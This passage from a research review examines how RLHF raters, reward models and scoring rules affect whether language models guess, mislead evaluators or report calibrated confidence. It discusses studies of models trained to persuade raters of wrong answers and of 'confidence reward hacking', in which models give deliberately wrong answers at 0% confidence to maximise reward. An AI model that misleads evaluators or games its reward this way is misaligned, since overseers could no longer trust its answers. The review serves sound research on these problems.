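Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. In the reading task, training cut the passages so short that GPT-4o judged about 86% to 88% of examples to have too little information to answer the question. The model could therefore rarely work out the right answer. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could not check the answer, and the main thing they could reward was a persuasive argument.

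They then rebuilt one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved accuracy in the original setup. When they removed the full passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model or its prompts.

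In their replication, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they checked the programming task only lightly. They found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code. By their account, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators also lack the time to check long sources. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these limits.

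The human results still show that people approved more wrong outputs from these particular models after training. They are much weaker evidence that competent RLHF has this effect, or one as large. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in production systems trained on user feedback. The shop experiment by Liang and colleagues, which rewarded customer satisfaction, also supports the concern about this incentive.

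The two studies suggest that the outcome depends on whether the reward contains information about the truth. A rater with the Act in front of her can reward "30 days" because it is right. If she has only the model's explanation, she mostly rewards explanations that sound right. This conclusion rests on small models and one repeated setting, but it agrees with another finding from Wen and colleagues. Training on actual correctness made outputs more correct, and the remaining errors misled evaluators far less often.

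### How rater error rewards guessing

An example with invented numbers shows how raters can teach a model to guess although nobody intends it. Suppose raters approve 85% of right answers, 55% of persuasive wrong answers and 20% of abstentions, and an approval is worth one point. If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$0.85\,p + 0.55\,(1-p) = 0.55 + 0.30\,p$$

A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.58 points from the raters in this example, while "I don't know" earns 0.20. Even a guess that is certain to be wrong earns 0.55. Under accuracy grading, which Kalai and colleagues blame for much guessing, the guess with a 10% chance would average 0.10 and "I don't know" would earn zero. The raters therefore create a stronger incentive to guess than a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining.

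Human ratings also reward persuasion more than knowledge. If the model improved its chance of being right from 10% to 20%, its expected score would rise by 0.03. If it instead made its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approved 65% of them, its expected score would rise by 0.09.

More careful raters would change this only if they caught nearly all of the errors. The next table keeps the other approval rates fixed.

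| Wrong answers approved | Score of a guess with a 10% chance | Chance at which guessing beats abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.58 | any |
| 20% | 0.27 | any above zero |
| 10% | 0.18 | above 13% |
| 5% | 0.13 | above 19% |

Developers could also ask raters to rate abstentions more favourably. If raters approved 60% of abstentions and still approved 55% of wrong answers, abstaining would earn more approval on average than answering whenever the model's chance of being right was below 17%. Raters would then have to distinguish questions the model cannot answer from those it could answer but declines, which again requires knowledge they may lack.

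Approval rates are a simplification, because in practice raters usually compare answers. The 55% figure is still plausible. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved between 48% and 70% of wrong outputs after the models were trained, although the rewards used in that training were unusually poor.

### What users know that the model does not

Some people have information that neither a rater nor the model has. The lawyer may own a copy of the Act, and a tenant who appealed too late has learned how long the appeal period is. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether a model can use such knowledge. The researchers took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user complained about an answer, corrected it or questioned it. Two models then revised the answers, once with the user's comment and once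 without it. The researchers also planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by reversing cause and effect or swapping names. For these, a model wrote the users' comments.

An automated judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision had resolved the issue.

| Model that revised the answer | Cases | Resolved without the comment | Resolved with the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
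| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | real | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | real | 26% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | planted errors | 49% | 81% |

Users' comments could help even when they didn't supply the right answer. With planted errors, the small model's success rate rose from 49% to 60% when users said only that the answer was wrong, and to 66% when they pointed out the problem without solving it. But for claims with cause and effect reversed, saying only that the answer was wrong lowered the large model's success rate from 85% to 80%.

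An automated judge often missed these improvements. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real cases in which only the revision made with the comment resolved the issue, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better. It preferred the corrected revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small model. With planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%.

One explanation is that a model has trouble judging corrections it could not have made itself. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the judge, chose the small model's corrected answer 88% of the time when Gemini could repair the error without help, but 72% when it needed the comment. Style seems to matter too. Revisions made without a comment more often changed the formatting or tone, and the judge tended to favour such changes. A developer who replaced people with an automated judge might therefore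 discard the corrections that contained the most new information.

The results for real conversations are uncertain because they depend on weak labels. Human annotators checked a sample of the labels, which record whether a revision resolved the issue. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real cases. The rise from 70% to 89% depends on these labels for real cases, and so does the selection of cases in which the judge apparently chose wrongly. In some of them, the judge may have been right and the label wrong.

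The measure also favours revisions made with the comment, because it scores them on whether they did what the user wanted. If a user wrongly insisted on 90 days, a revision that made the change could count as a success. The planted errors are better evidence, since the researchers knew what had to change. Only 47.9% of the real comments passed a filter for relevance to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest expressed personal wishes, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan. The models revised individual answers and received no training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the corrections would last.

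### Showing raters the evidence

Developers can also give ordinary raters more help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Raters who did their own research online judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and taking the majority vote raised accuracy to 80.6%.

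If five raters each had a 75% chance of being right and erred independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The observed gain is much smaller, which suggests that raters often make the same mistakes. Adding raters removes accidental errors but not shared ones, which a model can learn to exploit.

The researchers also trained a model to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the agreement between runs as its confidence. Its verdicts were right for 87.7% of all sentences, but for only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those 280, the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time.

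Sending the 280 uncertain sentences to people and leaving the rest to the model gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. When people also saw the search results and quotations the model had found, accuracy rose to 91.3%, higher than either people or the model achieved alone.

Raters who saw the model's explanation, verdict and confidence relied on them too much. Showing raters only search results and quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. For the 60-day answer, this would mean showing the rater the relevant section of the Act without a verdict. But the benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and the more leading forms of help began to lower their accuracy.

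Dividing the work by confidence also leaves the fact-checking model's confident errors in place, because no person would review them. The reported accuracies imply that the model misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it rated with higher confidence.

### Critiques and debate

A model can also help by writing a critique that points out possible flaws in an answer before a person rates it. According to a summary by Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained for this purpose in 2024, outperformed individual people, but people who worked with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters may always defer to an assistant that gives them a persuasive explanation. The model's critique can also contain confident errors.

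Debate is meant to limit this deference by giving the rater an opposing argument. Two models defend different answers, and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) treats consultancy as a stand-in for the feedback used in RLHF.

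In one study, 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true claim and another defended a false one, in three short turns each. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made a similar comparison with claims about COVID-19. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements in both studies.

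| Study | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |

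Debate helped judges in both studies, whereas a single adviser did not. In the newer study, single judges gained 16 points, partly because they started low. Their final accuracy was 9 points higher than with a single adviser, but they still chose the false claim about four times in ten. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the rise was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that a corrected belief carries over to related questions.

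A single adviser can also talk people out of correct beliefs. In the COVID-19 study, the accuracy of people who accepted the scientific consensus fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser contradicted their initial view. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. A rater who reads one confident answer and no opposing argument is in much the same position.

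Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Voting among several model judges did not significantly improve accuracy.

Debate seems to work best when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat consultancy when debaters can quote from a passage hidden from the judge, but earlier experiments in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers. Carro and colleagues also designed their own experiment so that one side always defended the truth. If two copies of a model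 lack the text of the Harbour Leases Act, one might argue for 60 days and the other for 90, and the judge would have to choose between them even though both are wrong.

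## Turning a judgement into a training signal

A reviewer's verdict that "60 days" is wrong affects a model only after the developers turn it into a reward, the number that reinforcement learning increases. They can turn the same verdict into different rewards. The model learns to guess if a wrong answer scores zero, the same as "I don't know", but it can learn to abstain if a wrong answer loses points.

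### Rewards learned from comparisons

In RLHF the number comes from a reward model. Developers train it on pairs of answers, one that the raters chose (*y<sub>c</sub>*) and one that they rejected (*y<sub>r</sub>*). If *R*(*x*, *y*) is the score for answer *y* to question *x*, training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points more than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points less. The formula does not measure truth, so any feature common in chosen answers, such as length or an assured tone, can raise the score.

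*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise refusals and admissions of uncertainty, so reward models learn to give confident answers high scores. The paper reasons from how developers collect preferences, and the evidence comes from other work. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from a test set for reward models and added a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to the end of each answer. In one condition, they paired two copies of the same answer, one ending with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was originally chosen or rejected. When a rejected answer had the high confidence score and the chosen answer had the low one, the models scored the rejected answer higher much more often than they had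 without the confidence scores.

Before RLHF, the language models' stated confidence was spread across the scale, and afterwards it was mostly near the top.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found the same bias in newer tests that used wording instead of numbers. An unbiased reward model should score a hedged wrong answer at least as high as a direct wrong answer, because the hedge warns the reader. All the reward models in the study significantly preferred the direct version. Their accuracy at picking out right answers also fell by an average of 22.6% when those answers expressed uncertainty. An intervention on the reward models significantly reduced the bias. Afterwards, they tended to favour the direct version when they had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version when they had not.

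Leng and colleagues tried to fix this by training the reward model on extra pairs in which high confidence should score higher than low confidence when the answer was chosen, and lower when it was rejected. Compared with standard RLHF, this lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error on a set of school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

Giving a bonus for hedging is simpler but unreliable, because hedges are a poor guide to errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. A model could also earn the bonus by hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, discourages this by reducing the reward for systematic hedging. Each hedge beyond an allowed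 number multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by 39%. For hedges to be informative, the reward has to depend on whether the answer is right.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected reward is

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda$$

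Abstaining earns zero, so answering pays only if this expression is positive, which means

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 3, the threshold is 75%. The table applies the rule to the 60-day answer, assuming the model's probability of 0.45 is also the real chance that such an answer is right.

| Penalty λ | Answering pays above | Expected reward for "60 days" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.45 |
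| 1 | 50% | −0.10 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −4.50 |
| 100 | 99% | −54.55 |

With no penalty, which is plain accuracy grading, the model should guess. With any of the penalties in the other rows it should abstain.

If a model follows the rule perfectly and answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold, say 75%, then on average more than 75% of its answers will be right. This requires the model to estimate its chances correctly. If it estimates a 95% chance when the true chance is 45%, it will answer, and under a penalty of 3 it will lose 1.20 points on average. Training on many such questions should make it answer them less often, but this may not carry over to subjects it has not trained on.

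*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses this reward in training and treats λ as a setting for how serious errors are, for example 1 for help with homework and 100 for medical diagnosis. But a fixed penalty suits only one kind of use. He, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that a developer who wants a different threshold generally has to train the model again or choose another one. A lawyer who asks both high-stakes and low-stakes questions would therefore need two models.

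### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose evaluations with an "open rubric", where the scoring of errors and abstentions is stated in the instructions. A question might come with the instruction that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The instruction can also offer partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 4 gives 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, and the best strategy stays the same.

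They argue that if a test doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, somebody has to guess how bad an error is. A made-up meaning for an acronym does little harm compared with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. When the question states the penalty, a model can guess where guessing is harmless and abstain elsewhere, and one test can measure both behaviours.

The experiment with a two-sample safeguard on SimpleQA shows how this changes a developer's incentives. Each cell of the table gives the model's score without the safeguard, then its score with it.

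| Model | Accuracy, no rubric in the question | Question states no penalty | Question states a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers all four scores in the first column and raises them in the other two. In the middle column, where errors carried no penalty, the researchers used a different safeguard. When the system's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. The small gains in that column therefore come from a second attempt at the question, so the right-hand column is better evidence that a stated penalty rewards a developer for making a model abstain.

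Stating the penalty did not make the models good at telling which questions they could answer correctly. With one exception, they abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the safeguard, all four had negative scores under penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be right, leaving it to the user whether to rely on it. The reward then has to make an accurate figure worth more than an impressive one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, take a point for a right answer and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence, which is the Brier score for a single answer. If *c* is the stated confidence and *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

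$$R = a - (c - a)^2$$

A right answer at 95% earns 1 − 0.05², or almost 1, and a wrong answer at 95% loses 0.90. For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,\big[1-(1-c)^2\big] - (1-p)\,c^2 \;=\; 2pc - c^2 \;=\; p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last form shows that the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the real chance, because (*c* − *p*)² is never negative and is zero only then. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.60 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 0.95 earns 0.36 − 0.35², or about 0.24.

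A scoring rule with this property is called proper, meaning that the expected score is best when the stated probability is the true one. Many plausible rules are improper. Suppose the reward were the stated confidence for a right answer and the negative of it for a wrong answer. At 80% confidence, a right answer would score 0.80 and a wrong one −0.80. The table compares the average rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

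| Stated confidence | Correctness minus squared error | Confidence won or lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The rule in the right-hand column also penalizes confident errors more than hesitant ones, but it still trains the model to express certainty whenever its answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

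With the proper rule, a model that states its real chance *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In our example, "60 days" at 45% would score 0.20 and "30 days" at 35% would score 0.12, if those probabilities are accurate. The model would still give the lawyer the wrong answer, "60 days", but with a stated confidence of 45% instead of 95%.

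### Rewards that pay for deliberate errors

The point for correctness is essential. Without it, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being correct earns −*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is −0.24 when *p* is 60%. A model with any doubt would therefore do best to give an answer it knows is wrong and report 0% confidence, which earns 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They worked out which rewards prevent it, and trained small models both with those rewards and with ones that allow it. Doubling the weight of the squared error is enough to cause the problem, because an honest model then earns 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. With the logarithmic score, another proper rule, plus a point for correctness,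 that threshold rises to about 65%. The table gives accuracy on two sets of questions for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training. The first set requires combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. The second consists of easier problems from a set of advanced mathematics.

| Reward | Questions on paragraphs, easy | Questions on paragraphs, hard | Advanced mathematics, easier problems |
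|---|---|---|---|
| correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| correctness minus the squared error | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |

With the doubled error term, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy questions about paragraphs and more than half on the hard ones. This fits the theory, since deliberate errors increase the reward only where the model is likely to fail anyway. Some of the models ended up answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The gap between the last two rows is a warning to developers, because the two rewards differ by a single factor and both seem like sensible ways to discourage overconfidence.

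The ordinary squared error penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but a lawyer may find overconfidence much more harmful. Tan and colleagues describe a range of safe rewards that penalise one more than the other. One of them gives *c*, the stated confidence, for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. If the real chance is 60%, stating 80% then loses about twice as much expected reward as stating 40%. Models trained with rewards from the cautious end of the range were generally less overconfident. In theory, this reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, but that guarantee is about the best policy, which training may not find, and training with it cut accuracy on the easier advanced problems to 33.1%.

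### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues used their reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question depends on two paragraphs. They removed neither, one or both of these paragraphs and always added irrelevant ones, so the model could answer some questions, might guess others and had little basis for answering the rest. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and finally a confidence level. The table compares the trained model with other methods on HotpotQA and on six question sets not used in training. Calibration error in the table is the ECE.

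| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on unseen sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| correctness only, with a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it gave an accuracy of 72.7% and a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the correctness-only reward.

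The results are more mixed on unseen material. Training for correctness alone made calibration worse than in the base model, while the new reward roughly halved the base model's calibration error to 0.21, which is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that their model could give high confidence to several incompatible answers. For example, it might assign 70% confidence to "60 days" in one attempt and to "30 days" in the next.

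The stated confidence was less good at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA its AUROC was 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 from token probability in the model trained on correctness alone. The reward mostly lowered the stated confidence to the right level. On the unseen datasets it also improved separation, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60.

The new reward improved calibration more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. When the model rewarded only for correctness also had to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. A variant that first learned from 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis had the best calibration in the mathematics experiment, but its accuracy on unseen sets was 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. Damani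 and colleagues suspect that the examples made it forget some of what it knew.

### One reward for every penalty

The penalty rule and the squared-error reward look unrelated, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived one from the other. Suppose the model states a confidence *c*, and a user with threshold *t* accepts the answer if *c* is at least *t* and otherwise treats it as an abstention. Wu and colleagues rescale the penalty rule so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1, which leaves the threshold at *t*. They then average over all users, with every threshold from 0 to 1 equally common. For a right answer the average is

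$$\int_0^c 1\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2c - c^2 = 1-(1-c)^2$$

and for a wrong answer it is −*c*². These are the rewards that Damani and colleagues use. A model that maximises them is therefore doing as well as possible for a crowd of users who differ in how much certainty they need, and nobody has to choose a penalty in advance.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in this way only on mathematics problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, and on the factual questions of SimpleQA. Calibration error here is a smoothed version of the ECE, and the AUROC is calculated from the model's stated confidence.

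| Model | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | BeyondAIME | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | BeyondAIME | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B, squared-error reward | BeyondAIME | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | BeyondAIME | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | SimpleQA | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, squared-error reward | SimpleQA | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
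| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

In mathematics, the small model solved far fewer problems than GPT-5 but was better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The test had only 100 problems, so small differences between models mean little, but this one is large.

The training transferred to SimpleQA: the model had practised only on mathematics, and its calibration error fell by almost half. Wu and colleagues describe the ability to judge one's own answers as a transferable skill. Yet the trained model answered only about 6% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was 0.46. If it had stated 6% confidence in every answer, the error would have been close to zero. The model was less overconfident about obscure facts but still not calibrated on them, and questions about the Harbour Leases Act resemble SimpleQA more than they resemble competition mathematics.

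The same study extended the method to individual claims. A reply to the lawyer could contain several, such as the length of the period, the day it starts and the court that hears the appeal, and the lawyer can't tell from one overall confidence which claim to check. The model therefore stated a confidence for each step of a solution, although the reward still depended only on the final answer. Multiplying these confidences into one figure can hide errors in them. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which may be about right for a wrong solution even though 80% is far too high for its bad steps. Using the lowest confidence instead forces the model to single out a weak step. On BeyondAIME, this version separated right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product and 0.62 for the untrained model. GPT-5 decided which steps were right, so these figures also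 depend on its judgement.

### Thresholds that the user sets

Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct method. They stated a random threshold in each prompt, in the style of an open rubric, and applied the matching penalty. The model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the threshold, and it declined too many questions even when the prompt set no penalty for errors. They concluded that training on many thresholds at once was too noisy.

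He and colleagues traced the failure to how GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, scales rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of four answers are right and two are wrong. At a threshold of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the scaled rewards are also 1 and −1. At 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the scaled rewards are again 1 and −1. The division erases the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one, except in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and such groups were rare.

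The remedy was to drop the division, but the penalty then grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, and a few severe penalties can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all rewards at threshold *t* by (1 − *t*)<sup>*b*</sup> and gradually raised *b* from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer and a wrong one are worth 1 and −9 at the start of training and 0.1 and −0.9 at the end. The ratio stays the same, so answering still has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

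They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model abstained more often, from about 19% of the time to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. The threshold had little effect with other methods for choosing between answering and abstaining. When prompted to answer every question, the smaller model was 57.4% accurate, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only on correctness. The larger model was 64.1% accurate, compared with 64.0%, so the training caused little or no loss of ability.

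Averaged over all questions, the larger model missed the requested accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A model trained with the reward of Damani and colleagues missed it by 2.5 points when a program withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. However, easy benchmarks with many questions dominate these averages. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the larger model missed its targets by 37 points. The targets averaged 45%, which implies that the model was right only about 9% of the time when it chose to answer. It was right on 8.3% of the questions when it had to answer them all, so abstaining did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

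He and his colleagues note that errors on such questions mostly come from missing knowledge, which leaves fewer answers worth keeping. A model that obeyed the stated threshold would then decline to answer nearly everything. The method works least well in this case, which is the one that matters to the lawyer.

### Rewards without a reference answer

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, so a program could check whether each output was right. Without a reference answer, developers have to use a substitute, usually raters' approval. A proper scoring rule works just as well mathematically in that case, but it trains the model to state the probability that raters will approve.

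Suppose raters approve 85% of right answers and 55% of persuasive wrong ones. If "60 days" has a 45% chance of being the right answer to a legal question, they would approve it about 69% of the time (0.55 + 0.30 × 0.45). A model trained perfectly on their verdicts would then put its confidence in "60 days" at 69%, which matches the approval rate but overstates the chance that the answer is legally correct.

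The penalty rule fails in a different way. With a penalty of 1, answering scores better than abstaining if the chance of approval is above 50%, which it always is here, so the model never abstains. With a penalty of 9, the chance has to be above 90%, which even right answers don't reach, so the model always abstains. Only penalties between about 1.2 and 5.7 would make it answer some questions and decline others. To find that range, the developers would have to know how often raters approve right and wrong answers, which requires reference answers for at least a sample of the questions.

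Leng and colleagues' second repair shows how this can happen with a reward model. It first scores the answer without its confidence. It then compares that score, *r*, with a running average of recent scores, *r̄*, and adds a bonus that depends on the stated confidence *s*:

$$\text{reward} = r + 2\,(r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If the average score is 1.0 and a persuasive explanation of the 60-day period scores 1.5, stating 95% confidence earns 1.95 and stating 45% earns 1.45, so training would raise the model's confidence in the error. Both repairs improved calibration in tests, which suggests that the reward model's scores carried some information about correctness, but the repairs can do no better than those scores.

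Reference answers don't remove the problem entirely, because graders make mistakes too. If a program marks one in ten right answers as wrong, a model that is always right will learn to state 90% confidence. Tan and colleagues list this grading noise among the limits of their work. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which would instead push confidence up.

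### Errors that calibration leaves in place

A good reference answer and a proper scoring rule can make stated confidence accurate, but calibration error is a poor substitute for an error rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right and always states 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error.

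High-confidence errors are harder to deal with. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence, about 50 of them are wrong, and those 50 have the same confidence figure as the rest. A reviewer who checks only the answers below 90% will never see them. Under the penalty rule, a developer could require confidence above 95% by deducting more than 19 points for an error, but the model would then withhold all 1,000 answers, including about 950 right ones. To separate the right answers from the wrong ones, the developer needs information that the stated confidence doesn't contain, such as the text of the Act.

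## How a correction takes effect

The correction "30 days, not 60" can be made in four ways. The lawyer can type it into the conversation, or the company that runs the assistant can add the Harbour Leases Act to the documents it searches. The developers can train the model further on the right answer, or they can edit the weights (parameters that multiply signals inside the model) that produce the wrong one. Only training and editing change the model itself, and they change it for every user.

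### In the conversation

When the lawyer writes "It's 30 days, not 60", the program adds her sentence to the text from which the model predicts the next token. This makes "30" more probable for the rest of the conversation, for instance when the assistant drafts a letter to her client. The model's parameters don't change, so the correction ends with the conversation, or earlier if the conversation grows too long for the model to process in full. Some assistants save notes for later conversations, but these also work by adding text.

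*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested which part of a user's correction leads a model to fix a wrong answer. The experiments used short factual questions and mostly small open models. They separated what the user does (asks again, agrees or objects) from any answer the user supplies. On Qwen2.5-7B, 81 answers were still wrong after one request to answer again. Further requests, up to the fifth turn, repaired two of them. Neither asking in a fresh conversation nor offering an option to abstain repaired any. Stating the right answer repaired 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. In replications on four models, every method that didn't supply an answer repaired less than 15% of the wrong answers.

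Don-Yehiya and colleagues found larger gains from comments that only called an answer wrong, but the models in their study could fix many of the errors without help, whereas Tran selected errors that remained after a second attempt.

Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B mostly repeated what the user had told them. On two of the question sets, 70% to 91% of their newly right answers copied the user's answer word for word. A plausible wrong answer from the user also turned many right answers into wrong ones. An objection without an alternative, such as "I think that's wrong", unsettled right answers but corrected almost no wrong ones.

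The model's internal signals were little help in telling good corrections from bad ones. Tran trained a probe on first answers and then kept it fixed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's estimate that the answer was right rose both when the model switched to the right answer and when it kept a wrong one. On new questions, this pattern held only for that model, with some support from Llama-3-8B.

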